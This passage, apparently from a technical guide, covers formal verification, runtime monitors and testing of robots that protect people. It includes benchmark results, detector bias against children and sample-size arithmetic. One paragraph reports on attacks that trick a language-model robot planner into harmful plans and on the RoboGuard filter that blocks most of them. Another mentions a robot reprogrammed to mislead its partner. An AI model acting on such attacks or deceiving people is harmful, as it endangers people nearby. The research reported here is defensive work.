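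The number of people causes the same problem. If four yes-or-no facts describe each person, ten people can be in about 1.1 trillion combinations of states. If the software treats people identically, the checker has to track only how many people are in each state, which leaves about 3.3 million combinations. This shortcut isn't valid if the software uses identification numbers to break ties, because then it matters who is in which state.

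### Three properties for a protecting robot

To write the main requirements in temporal logic, we can use these symbols for each person *i*:

- *aᵢ* is the total risk that the robot has added to the person over a set period.
- *Eᵢ* means that the person is in danger.
- *Rᵢ* means that the robot can reach them in time without exceeding anyone's risk cap.
- *Sᵢ* means that the robot has reached them in time or the danger to them has passed.
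- *Gᵢ* means that the person is the robot's current target.
- *Lᵢ* means that a release condition in the commitment rule holds for that target.

| Property in plain words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|
| The robot never exceeds the risk cap for anyone | □(*aᵢ* ≤ cap), for every *i* |
| If the robot can reach someone in danger, someone in danger is soon safe | □(((*E₁* ∧ *R₁*) ∨ … ∨ (*Eₙ* ∧ *Rₙ*)) → ◇≤t (*S₁* ∨ … ∨ *Sₙ*)) |
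| The robot drops a target only under a release condition | □(*Gᵢ* → (*Gᵢ* W *Lᵢ*)), for every *i* |

The symbol ◇≤t means "within *t* seconds", and *p* W *q* means that *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, or forever if *q* never does.

A robot that never moves satisfies the risk cap and the commitment rule, so the designer also needs the rescue property. The rescuer in the original experiment would have violated this property whenever it had time to save someone but saved nobody. The property's time limit is essential, because without it a robot that arrived an hour late could still satisfy the property.

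A robot with all three properties could still save the wrong person. To check the priority rule itself, the designer also needs to prove that the robot never selects an option when the rule ranks another available option higher. Dennis and colleagues proved a similar property for their engine.

Properties can also contradict each other. If *Rᵢ* left out the risk cap, the rescue property would require some rescues that the cap forbids, and no software could satisfy both. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a care robot with this problem. One rule requires it to call the emergency services soon after a smoke alarm. Another forbids calling them for several minutes if the robot finds someone on the floor who refuses help. Model checking showed that the rules conflict if the alarm sounds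 soon after the refusal. Designers should run this check before writing any control software, while the people who set the rules can still change them.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a property while the robot is working. It checks only the actual run, so it can handle software that is too complex for model checking. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes runtime verification as a complement to proof for systems that contain a large language model.

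A monitor for the commitment rule stores the robot's last target and raises an alarm if the target changes when no release condition has been met. A monitor for the risk cap keeps a running total of each person's risk and can block an action before the total exceeds the limit. The rescue property is harder to enforce. A monitor can start a timer when someone reachable is in danger, but once the timer runs out, it can only record the failure.

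A monitor that predicts failures could step in sooner. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes one that learns from past runs how an agent moves between a few simplified states. The monitor then estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe and raises an alert when the estimate falls below a threshold. A similar monitor could warn that a protecting robot is dithering while there is still time to commit to one person. Its warnings would be estimates, though, and could be wrong in situations unlike those past runs.

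Engineers can combine a monitor with proof by keeping the monitor simple enough to verify. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) did this for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot's navigation software was unverified, but a small separate program was meant to stop the robot when an obstacle came within 5 cm. The researchers used AJPF to prove that whenever this program records that the robot is too close, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. They used another tool to prove, in a model of the connecting software, that a stop request replaces every movement command with zero speed. In laboratory tests with moving obstacles, the robot stopped every time.

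The AJPF proof doesn't show that the robot physically stops, or that it stops in time. The program records that the robot has stopped as soon as it sends the command, so the property would hold even if the brakes failed. AJPF also can't handle explicit time limits, so the property doesn't require the robot to stop before it hits something. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the missing time limit and warn that stopping near a hazard may not be safe. A robot that stops on its way to save someone can also leave that person in danger.

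### Filters for learned and language models

Many newer robots choose their movements with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. Nobody can examine every state of such a network, so engineers often add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes it only as much as needed to keep the robot within safe limits. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) warns that these changes can put the robot in situations the network never saw in training. It proposes training on more varied demonstrations so that the network handles such situations better.

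*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a filter for robots that plan with a language model. A second language model, which users can't send instructions to, translates general safety rules into temporal logic that fits the robot's surroundings. Conventional software then checks the plan against the translated rules and replaces any plan that fails. When the researchers tried to trick the planner into harmful behaviour, the strongest attack prepared with no access to the filter succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The robot could still do all the safe tasks in the test. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal workings succeeded 5.2% of the time.

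Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the final plan always satisfies the temporal-logic rules. The remaining failures came from translating general rules into temporal logic, for instance when the language model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. The general rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. A robot that stands still while someone drowns satisfies all three, and the rule against entering hazardous areas could forbid a rescue.

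Filters that check one action at a time can also let a robot into a dead end. The rescuer reached one when it moved to the far corner of the grid, a move that was safe at the time but put person 2 out of reach. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) propose a method that favours actions from which the robot can probably finish its task safely. In six simulated settings, the method reduced a measure of unsafe behaviour by between 1.9% and 57.5%, while the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original.

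Another approach is to build the priorities into the choice of action. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, present a short program that counts how many ethical properties each action violates, starting with the most important. If two actions violate the same number at every level, the program reports that it can't decide, because an arbitrary tie-break would give "a false impression of ethical certainty". On the grid, such a report could have alerted the designers that the robot was using distance to the goal to make a choice that affected people's safety.

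The program records only whether an action violates a property, not how badly. If the property is that nobody is left in danger, helping the eight and helping the one each violate it once, so the program reports a tie. A robot with five seconds to act would still need the layered rule's random draw to choose between them.

### What a proof assumes

All these proofs concern the robot's model of the world. Bremner and colleagues say they can't show that an agent always does the right thing, but can show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". If the sensors miss someone, *Eᵢ* stays false and the robot can ignore that person without violating the rescue property. If the software wrongly predicts that someone will turn away from the hole, it can still choose correctly based on that false prediction.

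Engineers can include some of these errors in the calculation. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes work that adds the uncertainty of learned perception to the verification of mobile robots. Suppose the sensors detect 95% of people in danger, and the software correctly predicts the movements of 90% of those detected. If the robot can help only when both succeed, it can save at most 85.5% of the people in danger, even if its decision software is perfect. Engineers have to measure these percentages, which may differ between groups of people.

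The model also simplifies space and time. According to Lamport's argument about Buridan's ass, no physical robot can satisfy the rescue property from every starting position. A program on a grid can satisfy it, because the grid leaves out the positions in between. A finer grid would be more realistic but have more states to check. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes this tension between realism, computing time and the strength of the guarantee as a central difficulty in using such methods on real robots.

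Finally, a proof applies only to the version of the software that engineers checked. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) programmed a robot to help a second robot, standing in for a person, win a simple game. Changing one line of code made the first robot mislead its partner into losing. A manufacturer should therefore repeat the proof after every update, including changes to the severity scores or the precedence order, and the robot should run only versions that have passed.

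## How to test the robot's behaviour in simulation and with people

A formal proof covers only the robot's model of the world, so it can't show whether the cameras will pick out a child or whether people will feel safe near the robot. To find out, engineers have to run the robot, first in simulation and then among people. Researchers in social navigation have built many benchmarks (fixed sets of situations and measurements for comparing robots) for such tests. Most of them measure how well a robot travels among people, not whom it protects.

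### What the benchmarks measure

After a symposium on social navigation, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, recommended a common set of measurements. They cover:

- whether the robot reaches its goal, and whether it collides, runs out of time or stops making progress;
- how long the trip takes and how far the robot travels;
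- how smoothly it moves;
- how close it comes to people, including the smallest distance and the share of the trip spent within a set distance of someone.

One widely used score combines success with path length. A failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the robot's route. A robot that travels 12.5 m when the shortest route is 10 m scores 0.8, even if it took the longer route to go around people who were talking. Almost all the measurements describe the robot's own trip. The main exception is the time that a chosen group of cooperating agents, which can include people, takes to reach their goals.

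Francis and colleagues advise developers to reject bad software in simulation, then ask people who have met the robot what they thought of it, and they call these reports the gold standard. They also want researchers to publish the spread of results as well as averages, because rare bad outcomes matter most for safety. Some symposium participants had seen robots collide with visitors after avoiding the development team for a long time. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robot's way. Every trial should therefore include some people who are new to the robot.

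Simulators differ in how their pedestrians move. *SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) builds its scenarios from recordings of real pedestrians. The simulated people follow the recorded paths, so they walk realistically but can't react to the robot. If the robot cuts in front of someone, that person keeps walking as recorded, so the simulation can't measure how much the robot delays people.

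Tsoi, Hussein and colleagues (2020) introduced *SEAN*, a simulator with realistic images and moving pedestrians. Its successor, SEAN 2.0, uses a social force model, which pulls each simulated person towards a goal and pushes them away from obstacles and other people. The pedestrians therefore react, but only according to this formula. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NavIsaacLab* that such rules produce too little variety, and that existing simulators typically give the robot perfect information about its surroundings. A robot can do well in such a simulator even if its real cameras would miss many of the people nearby.

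### How an average hides one person

Suppose ten people cross a lobby that a robot is patrolling. One planner delays each of them by 1 second. Another delays nine of them by 0.2 seconds and the tenth, who uses a walking frame, by 8 seconds. The average delay is 1 second with the first planner and 0.98 seconds with the second, so a benchmark that reports only averages would rank the second planner higher, even though it puts most of the delay on one person.

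The worst-decile burden is the average delay or discomfort among the tenth of people who bear the most. It reveals the problem here because it is 1 second with the first planner and 8 seconds with the second.

Averaging the robot's smallest distance from people on each trip can miss a burden that falls on the same person every day. If the robot comes as close as 30 cm to someone on each of 100 trips, the average is 30 cm whether it passed 100 different people or the same receptionist 100 times. Testers can tell these cases apart only if they track each person across runs.

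### Delays in 7,488 simulated runs

In PopNavShift, published in September 2026, Tan and colleagues tested whether the best planner for one population is also the best for another. They gave 600 fictional personas to Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google language model, which chose how each persona would respond to a robot in eight standard encounters. Fixed formulas turned the answers into settings for a simulated pedestrian, such as walking speed, preferred clearance and willingness to yield. The researchers then formed eight populations, some of which overlap:

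| Population | Who is in it | Number of profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | Identical pedestrians with the median settings | 1 |
| Mixed | All the personas | 600 |
| High time pressure | Those with a deadline or an emergency | 49 |
| Mobility support | Those who need help with movement | 45 |
| High caution | The most cautious | 170 |
| Low robot trust | Those who trust robots little | 197 |
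| Matched base | Those in little or no hurry | 202 |
| Matched deadline | The same 202, now with a deadline | 202 |

The robot used one of three controllers. The reactive controller changes the robot's course only when a conflict is close. The early-yielding controller makes the robot pull aside and wait for people to pass. Robot-ORCA uses the shared-avoidance method described in the discussion of crowds.

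Tan and colleagues prepared 312 encounters on pavements, at crossings, in bottlenecks and in similar places. They ran each one with every combination of population and controller, for 7,488 robot runs, and also with every population but no robot, for another 2,496. A pedestrian's added delay is their travel time with the robot minus their travel time without it.

| Result | Reactive | Early yielding | Robot-ORCA |
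|---|---|---|---|
| Reached goal | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Hit a pedestrian | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Average robot travel time | 22.9 s | 28.4 s | 24.2 s |
| Average added delay | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Worst-decile added delay | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |

Under every controller, the most-delayed tenth of people waited about four times as long as the average, so they had about 40% of the total delay. The early-yielding controller gives pedestrians the most priority, but it hit them about twice as often as the other controllers did.

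Tan and colleagues then compared the two matched populations, which differ only in time pressure. The deadline reversed 8.6% of the rankings between pairs of controllers when they were ranked by the robot's travel time, 22.4% when ranked by mean pedestrian delay and 23.9% when ranked by worst-decile delay. Hurried pedestrians lost less time with the reactive controller and Robot-ORCA, but more with early yielding. A manufacturer that tests only with relaxed pedestrians could therefore choose the wrong controller for a railway station at rush hour, and would be unlikely to notice the mistake from the robot's travel times.

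Some of the reversals came from runs in which the robot never reached its goal. Across all pairs of populations, counting only encounters that every controller completed cut the reversal rate from 8.7% to 5.0% for travel time and from 24.8% to 22.1% for worst-decile pedestrian delay. In a smaller test with a different model of how pedestrians move, the deadline and other changes reversed 2.4% of rankings on travel time and 34.6% on worst-decile delay, compared with 3.2% and 9.8% for the same encounters under the original model. Rankings on delay reversed more often than rankings on travel time under both models, but the gap was much larger under the second model.

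The pedestrians are synthetic, and nobody checked the language model's answers against how real people move. The simulation treats each person as a disk, gives the robot perfect information about the people nearby, and leaves out people walking in groups and the shape of wheelchairs. The simulation shows that the choice of test population can change the result, but we can't use it to predict how long a robot would delay anyone on a real pavement.

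The worst-decile figures are also rough in the smallest scenes. A head-on encounter has one pedestrian, and Tan and colleagues combined three versions of each scene, so the worst-decile figure is the longest of three delays.

### A benchmark with a real robot

*RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight controllers on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, running each controller five times in each of eight situations, 320 runs in total. The situations included passing someone in a corridor, crossing the paths of several people, turning a blind corner and dealing with a curious person who deliberately blocked the way. Thirty volunteers took part in varying combinations and rated the robot afterwards without being told which controller it had used.

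The robot reached its goal in 278 of 320 runs. In the other 42, it ran out of time 24 times, hit the surroundings 8 times, hit a person 7 times and had a software failure 3 times. Over half the failures were timeouts, which may be harmless for a delivery robot but not for one on its way to an emergency.

The blind-corner results show why testers shouldn't judge a robot by distance alone. One cautious controller kept an average of 0.83 m from the nearest person, more than any other, but reached the goal in only one of its five runs. It had stopped in the turn just as a pedestrian appeared. Another controller, which combined longer planning with a penalty for disturbing people, averaged 0.52 m and reached the goal in all five runs.

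A standard planner with a penalty zone around each person was the most reliable, succeeding in all 40 of its runs. But in a room with three people, it came within an average of 0.23 m of the nearest person, and participants rated its safety at 2.47 out of 5. A more cautious version of the planner also succeeded every time in that room, kept 0.53 m away and was rated 4.20 for safety.

Trepella and colleagues ran each combination only five times, so they could confirm few of these differences statistically. The human ratings differed significantly between controllers only for natural movement at the blind corner. The volunteers were 20 to 40 years old, three quarters were men, and most had some familiarity with robots. They walked slowly in an area of 4 by 5 metres, and the robot never exceeded 0.6 metres a second.

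The tracking cameras gave the robot everyone's position, so the benchmark didn't test whether it could detect people by itself, but it did test computing speed. The attention planner by Chen, Liu and colleagues did well in simulation but could make only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer. At 0.6 metres a second, the robot would have travelled 1.2 metres between decisions, so the researchers left that planner out.

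The published distance measurements cover only the closest person. But each volunteer wore a distinct set of markers, and the researchers released all the recorded paths, so someone could check whether the robot repeatedly crowded the same person within a run.

### Measurements compared with human ratings

In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) tested whether such measurements agree with what people think of a robot. They recorded 24 runs and showed them as overhead animations to 70 people in Italy, Spain and France. The raters scored how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it anticipated people's movements.

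The researchers divided the runs into two groups by their ratings, and separately by 11 common measurements. They compared the two divisions using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The score was −0.04, so the 11 measurements together reproduced the division by ratings no better than chance.

Five of the measurements did much better, with a score of 0.54: the robot's average speed, its average distance from the closest person, the shares of time it spent in people's intimate and personal space, and a measure of social force. This result is probably too optimistic, because the researchers used the same 24 runs to pick the best of 2,047 combinations and to score it. They would need to test the five measurements on new runs to know how well they work.

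Distance and intrusion correlated with several of the ratings, but no measurement captured smoothness well. The raters also watched dots on a screen, which is very different from having a robot come up behind you. A developer can use the five measurements to discard bad software early, but needs to test the robot around people to learn whether they feel safe.

### Tests that involve choosing whom to protect

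A robot could pass all these navigation tests without ever choosing between two people in danger. Tests for robots that run on language models come closer to testing that choice, because they involve danger directly. The original ASIMOV benchmark, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), has a model judge whether an instruction is desirable in a given situation.

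Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, expanded it into ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, with questions about the likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action;
- 287 short videos, with questions about the danger and the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury;
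- 164 images, in which the model must point to objects it can handle within its physical limits.

In one scenario, a three-year-old has taken a pill from his grandmother's pill case, and the proposed action is to tell her. On average, the leading models of September 2025 identified the type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios, but the best score for judging an action's effect was only 74%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well on timing, came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos. Current models may score much higher, but none of the questions requires a model to choose which of two people to help.

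Newer tests have a similar gap. *GuardianBench* (2026) keeps the scene fixed, varies the instruction and checks whether the model carries it out or refuses. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) allows more responses, including recovering without help or handing over to a human. *Multi-scale Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Evolving Environments* (2026) describes HAZARD, in which an agent must rescue valuable objects, not people, from fire, flood or wind.

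The closest match is the simulated rescue in *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026). A user assigns a rescue vehicle to one victim, John, but it may come across others on the way, and every victim has a deadline. The simulation compares agents into which the researchers wrote different moral rules. A utilitarian agent drives through hazards and turns aside to rescue Sheila, while a "dutiful" one avoids hazards and picks up Max only after making sure that it can still save John. To use the simulation as a safety test, a manufacturer would have to add the approved priority rule and count how often its own robot departs from that rule.

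In written tests for *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026), six language models decided who should receive treatment first. One of them, Qwen, put a hand injury above ringing in the ear when it ranked ten complaints, but picked the ringing ear in 199 of 200 runs when it had only those two to choose from. A third person's arrival could therefore change how a robot using such a model chooses between the first two, as a third group's arrival can under the layered rule. Testers should repeat each choice with different numbers of people present.

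### People the detector misses

A priority rule can protect only the people the robot detects. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images containing 19,524 adults and 591 children, all labelled by hand.

| Conditions | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 23.75% | 43.89% |
| Day | 18.80% | 41.25% |
| Night | 37.72% | 63.20% |

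All eight detectors missed a larger share of children than of adults. Even the two best missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children. The average differences by gender (1.19 percentage points) and skin tone (0.44 percentage points) were small, but at night six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) already found that all 24 of the best detectors of the time were worse at detecting children than adults. Children take up fewer pixels, and they run and bend down more than adults. They are also rarer in the images used to train detectors, partly because many are at school when the pictures are taken. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) still describes children as harder to detect, but notes reported gains from the recent YOLO26 detectors on small objects and dense scenes.

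Posture also affects detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors missed people more often when their legs were together, which usually means they were standing still, and when they were seen from the side. Hiding the lower body impaired detection more than hiding the head or upper body. A guard robot could therefore have particular trouble detecting someone standing behind a counter.

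The confidence a detector needs before it reports a person also strongly affects how many people it misses. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised this threshold from 0 to 0.75, the share of people missed rose from 1.2% to 10.8% with one detector and from 7.2% to 60.6% with another. A designer who raises the threshold to avoid false alarms may cause the robot to miss more real people.

Camera position can affect detection more than a person's age does. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), a detector using footage from raised cameras found 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in another. A building's security cameras may therefore be a poor substitute for sensors on the robot.

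### Why equal weights become unequal

If the software detects a person with probability *q* and gives everyone it detects the weight *w*, that person's average weight in the robot's decision is:

*effective weight = q × w*

With the average rates from Li and colleagues, *q* is 0.56 for a child and 0.76 for an adult. A child therefore counts about 74% as much as an adult on average, and 59% as much at night, even though the designer set every *w* to the same number.

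Suppose five children are at one end of a building and four adults at the other, all in equal danger, and the robot's rule is to go to the larger group. With the same rates, and if it detects each person independently, the robot will correctly count more children than adults in only 29% of cases. It will count more adults in 43% and equal numbers in 27%.

If the robot misses children more often than adults, the designer has to improve detection, for example by training on more images of children, lowering the detection threshold or adding a sensor. Raising the weight for children would help only those the robot detects, and they would then count for more than adults.

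Looking again helps if the errors are independent. A robot that misses a child in 44% of images would then miss that child in five images in a row only 1.6% of the time. But errors in successive images are rarely independent. If a low wall hides the child in one image, it will probably hide them in the next four.

These studies used images from cars, so a slow robot with a laser rangefinder may do much better. The manufacturer has to measure the actual robot's detection rates separately for each group it will meet. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) argues that measuring groups separately is essential for humanoid robots because biased perception could make them attend less to some people. Testers can also include detection errors in simulations of the robot's decisions, as *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) did in 10,000 simulations of a crossing signal that gives vulnerable pedestrians more time.

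### Five tests of a priority rule

Before testing, the manufacturer should write down what the approved rule requires in each situation. Otherwise, almost any behaviour can look reasonable afterwards.

In a **swap test**, two people exchange places while the danger at each place stays the same. The robot should go to the same place as before, unless the rule gives one of them special protection. Testers should swap the people's identification numbers, order in the software's list and appearance separately, to tell which one caused any difference. Swapping an adult-sized dummy with a child-sized one also tests detection.

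One test is to add people to a group and check when the robot changes its choice. In the earlier choice between eight people and one, the layered rule with its 70% margin sends the robot to the one. Adding a ninth person at the same risk raises the cut-off from 0.28 to 0.315 injuries. Helping the lone person prevents only 0.30, so the robot should now go to the group. If it doesn't switch until the group has eleven people, the software may be failing to count some of them. Adding people who are in no danger shouldn't change the choice.

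**Move one person away.** Nine people stay at one end of a path while the tenth walks away a metre at a time. With a reach of 7.5 m, the costs discussed earlier predict different results:

| Cost that decides where the robot waits | The tenth person loses protection beyond | The other nine lose protection beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances | 7.5 m | Never |
| Sum of squared distances | 8.3 m | 75 m |
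| Largest distance | 15 m | 15 m |
| People outside reach | 15 m | Never |

One robot can protect all ten people until the tenth is 15 m away. If that person loses protection at 8 m, the cause is the cost function, not the robot's speed. Testers should also have the robot pass between the tenth person and the other nine, and measure how closely it passes each person.

Testers should create exact ties, in which two people in equal danger stand at equal distances on opposite sides of the robot. They record how often the robot changes target and whether it reaches anyone in time. They should then repeat the test with near-ties, in which one person is slightly closer or in slightly more danger.

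The report should give separate results for each person in the test: the number of emergencies, how often the robot arrived in time, the longest wait, the added delay, and the time the robot spent inside their comfort distance. Averages can follow these figures but shouldn't replace them. The report can use codes instead of names.

### How many runs are enough

The two-person rescue experiment had 14 failures in 33 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 27% to 59%. Halving the width of that interval would take roughly four times as many runs, which would narrow it to about 34% to 51% if the failure rate stayed the same.

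A run without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough runs to bring this chance down to 5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
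| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs if none fail and 473 if one does. The most reliable controller in RESONATE succeeded in all 40 runs, which rules out a failure rate above about 7% in that mix of situations.

The same arithmetic applies to each group separately. If a robot succeeds in 300 runs but only 30 of them involve a wheelchair user, its failure rate for wheelchair users could still be as high as 9.5%. Repeating a simulation 300 times from identical starting conditions counts as only one run if nothing else in it varies.

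Comparisons can need even more runs. If a random tie-break should favour each of two people half the time but favours one of them 60% of the time, testers need about 200 ties for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. They need about 2,200 encounters with each group for the same chance of detecting that the robot misses 5% of adults but 7% of children.

### From simulation to public spaces

Thousands of emergencies are affordable only in simulation, while only people can show how people react. Testers can therefore proceed in stages:

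1. Test the detector on recordings from the robot's own sensors, with separate results for each group.
2. Run the five tests in simulation with several pedestrian populations and with realistic detection errors.
3. Run the physical robot with dummies or other robots in place of people, and measure its speed, braking and turning.
4. Bring in informed adult volunteers. A coloured light can mark who is "in danger", so nobody faces a real threat.
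5. Run supervised trials at the site where the robot will work, including people who have never met it.

RESONATE is a useful model for the fourth stage. The researchers obtained ethics approval and written consent, limited the robot's speed and stopped any run after 60 seconds. A robot that has to sprint to someone's aid also needs tests at its emergency speed, but those tests should use dummies until the robot has shown that it can stop in time. Children should take part only with a guardian's consent and after tests with child-sized dummies have gone well.

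At every stage, the robot should log whom it detected, each person's estimated risk, the score of each option, its target and the reason for any change. It should also log random draws, operator interventions and the software version. The log can't include people the robot's sensors missed, so testers need separate cameras or observers to record everyone present. If an operator steps in to prevent a collision, the run should count as a failure, because otherwise the results would make the robot look safer than it is.

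The team should set stop conditions before the first run. Any injury, unexpected contact with a person or breach of the risk cap should halt the trial until someone has found the cause. For less serious failures, such as arriving late in a mock rescue, the team can halt the trial after a set number. If the limit is two failures within 30 runs, the team has an 82% chance of stopping a robot that fails 10% of the time and a 4% chance of stopping one that fails 1% of the time.

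The count should apply to each group as well as to the whole trial. If two late arrivals in 300 runs both involved the same person standing apart from the others, the team should stop and investigate, even if the overall rate looks acceptable. The count of successful runs goes back to zero after any software change that could affect the result.
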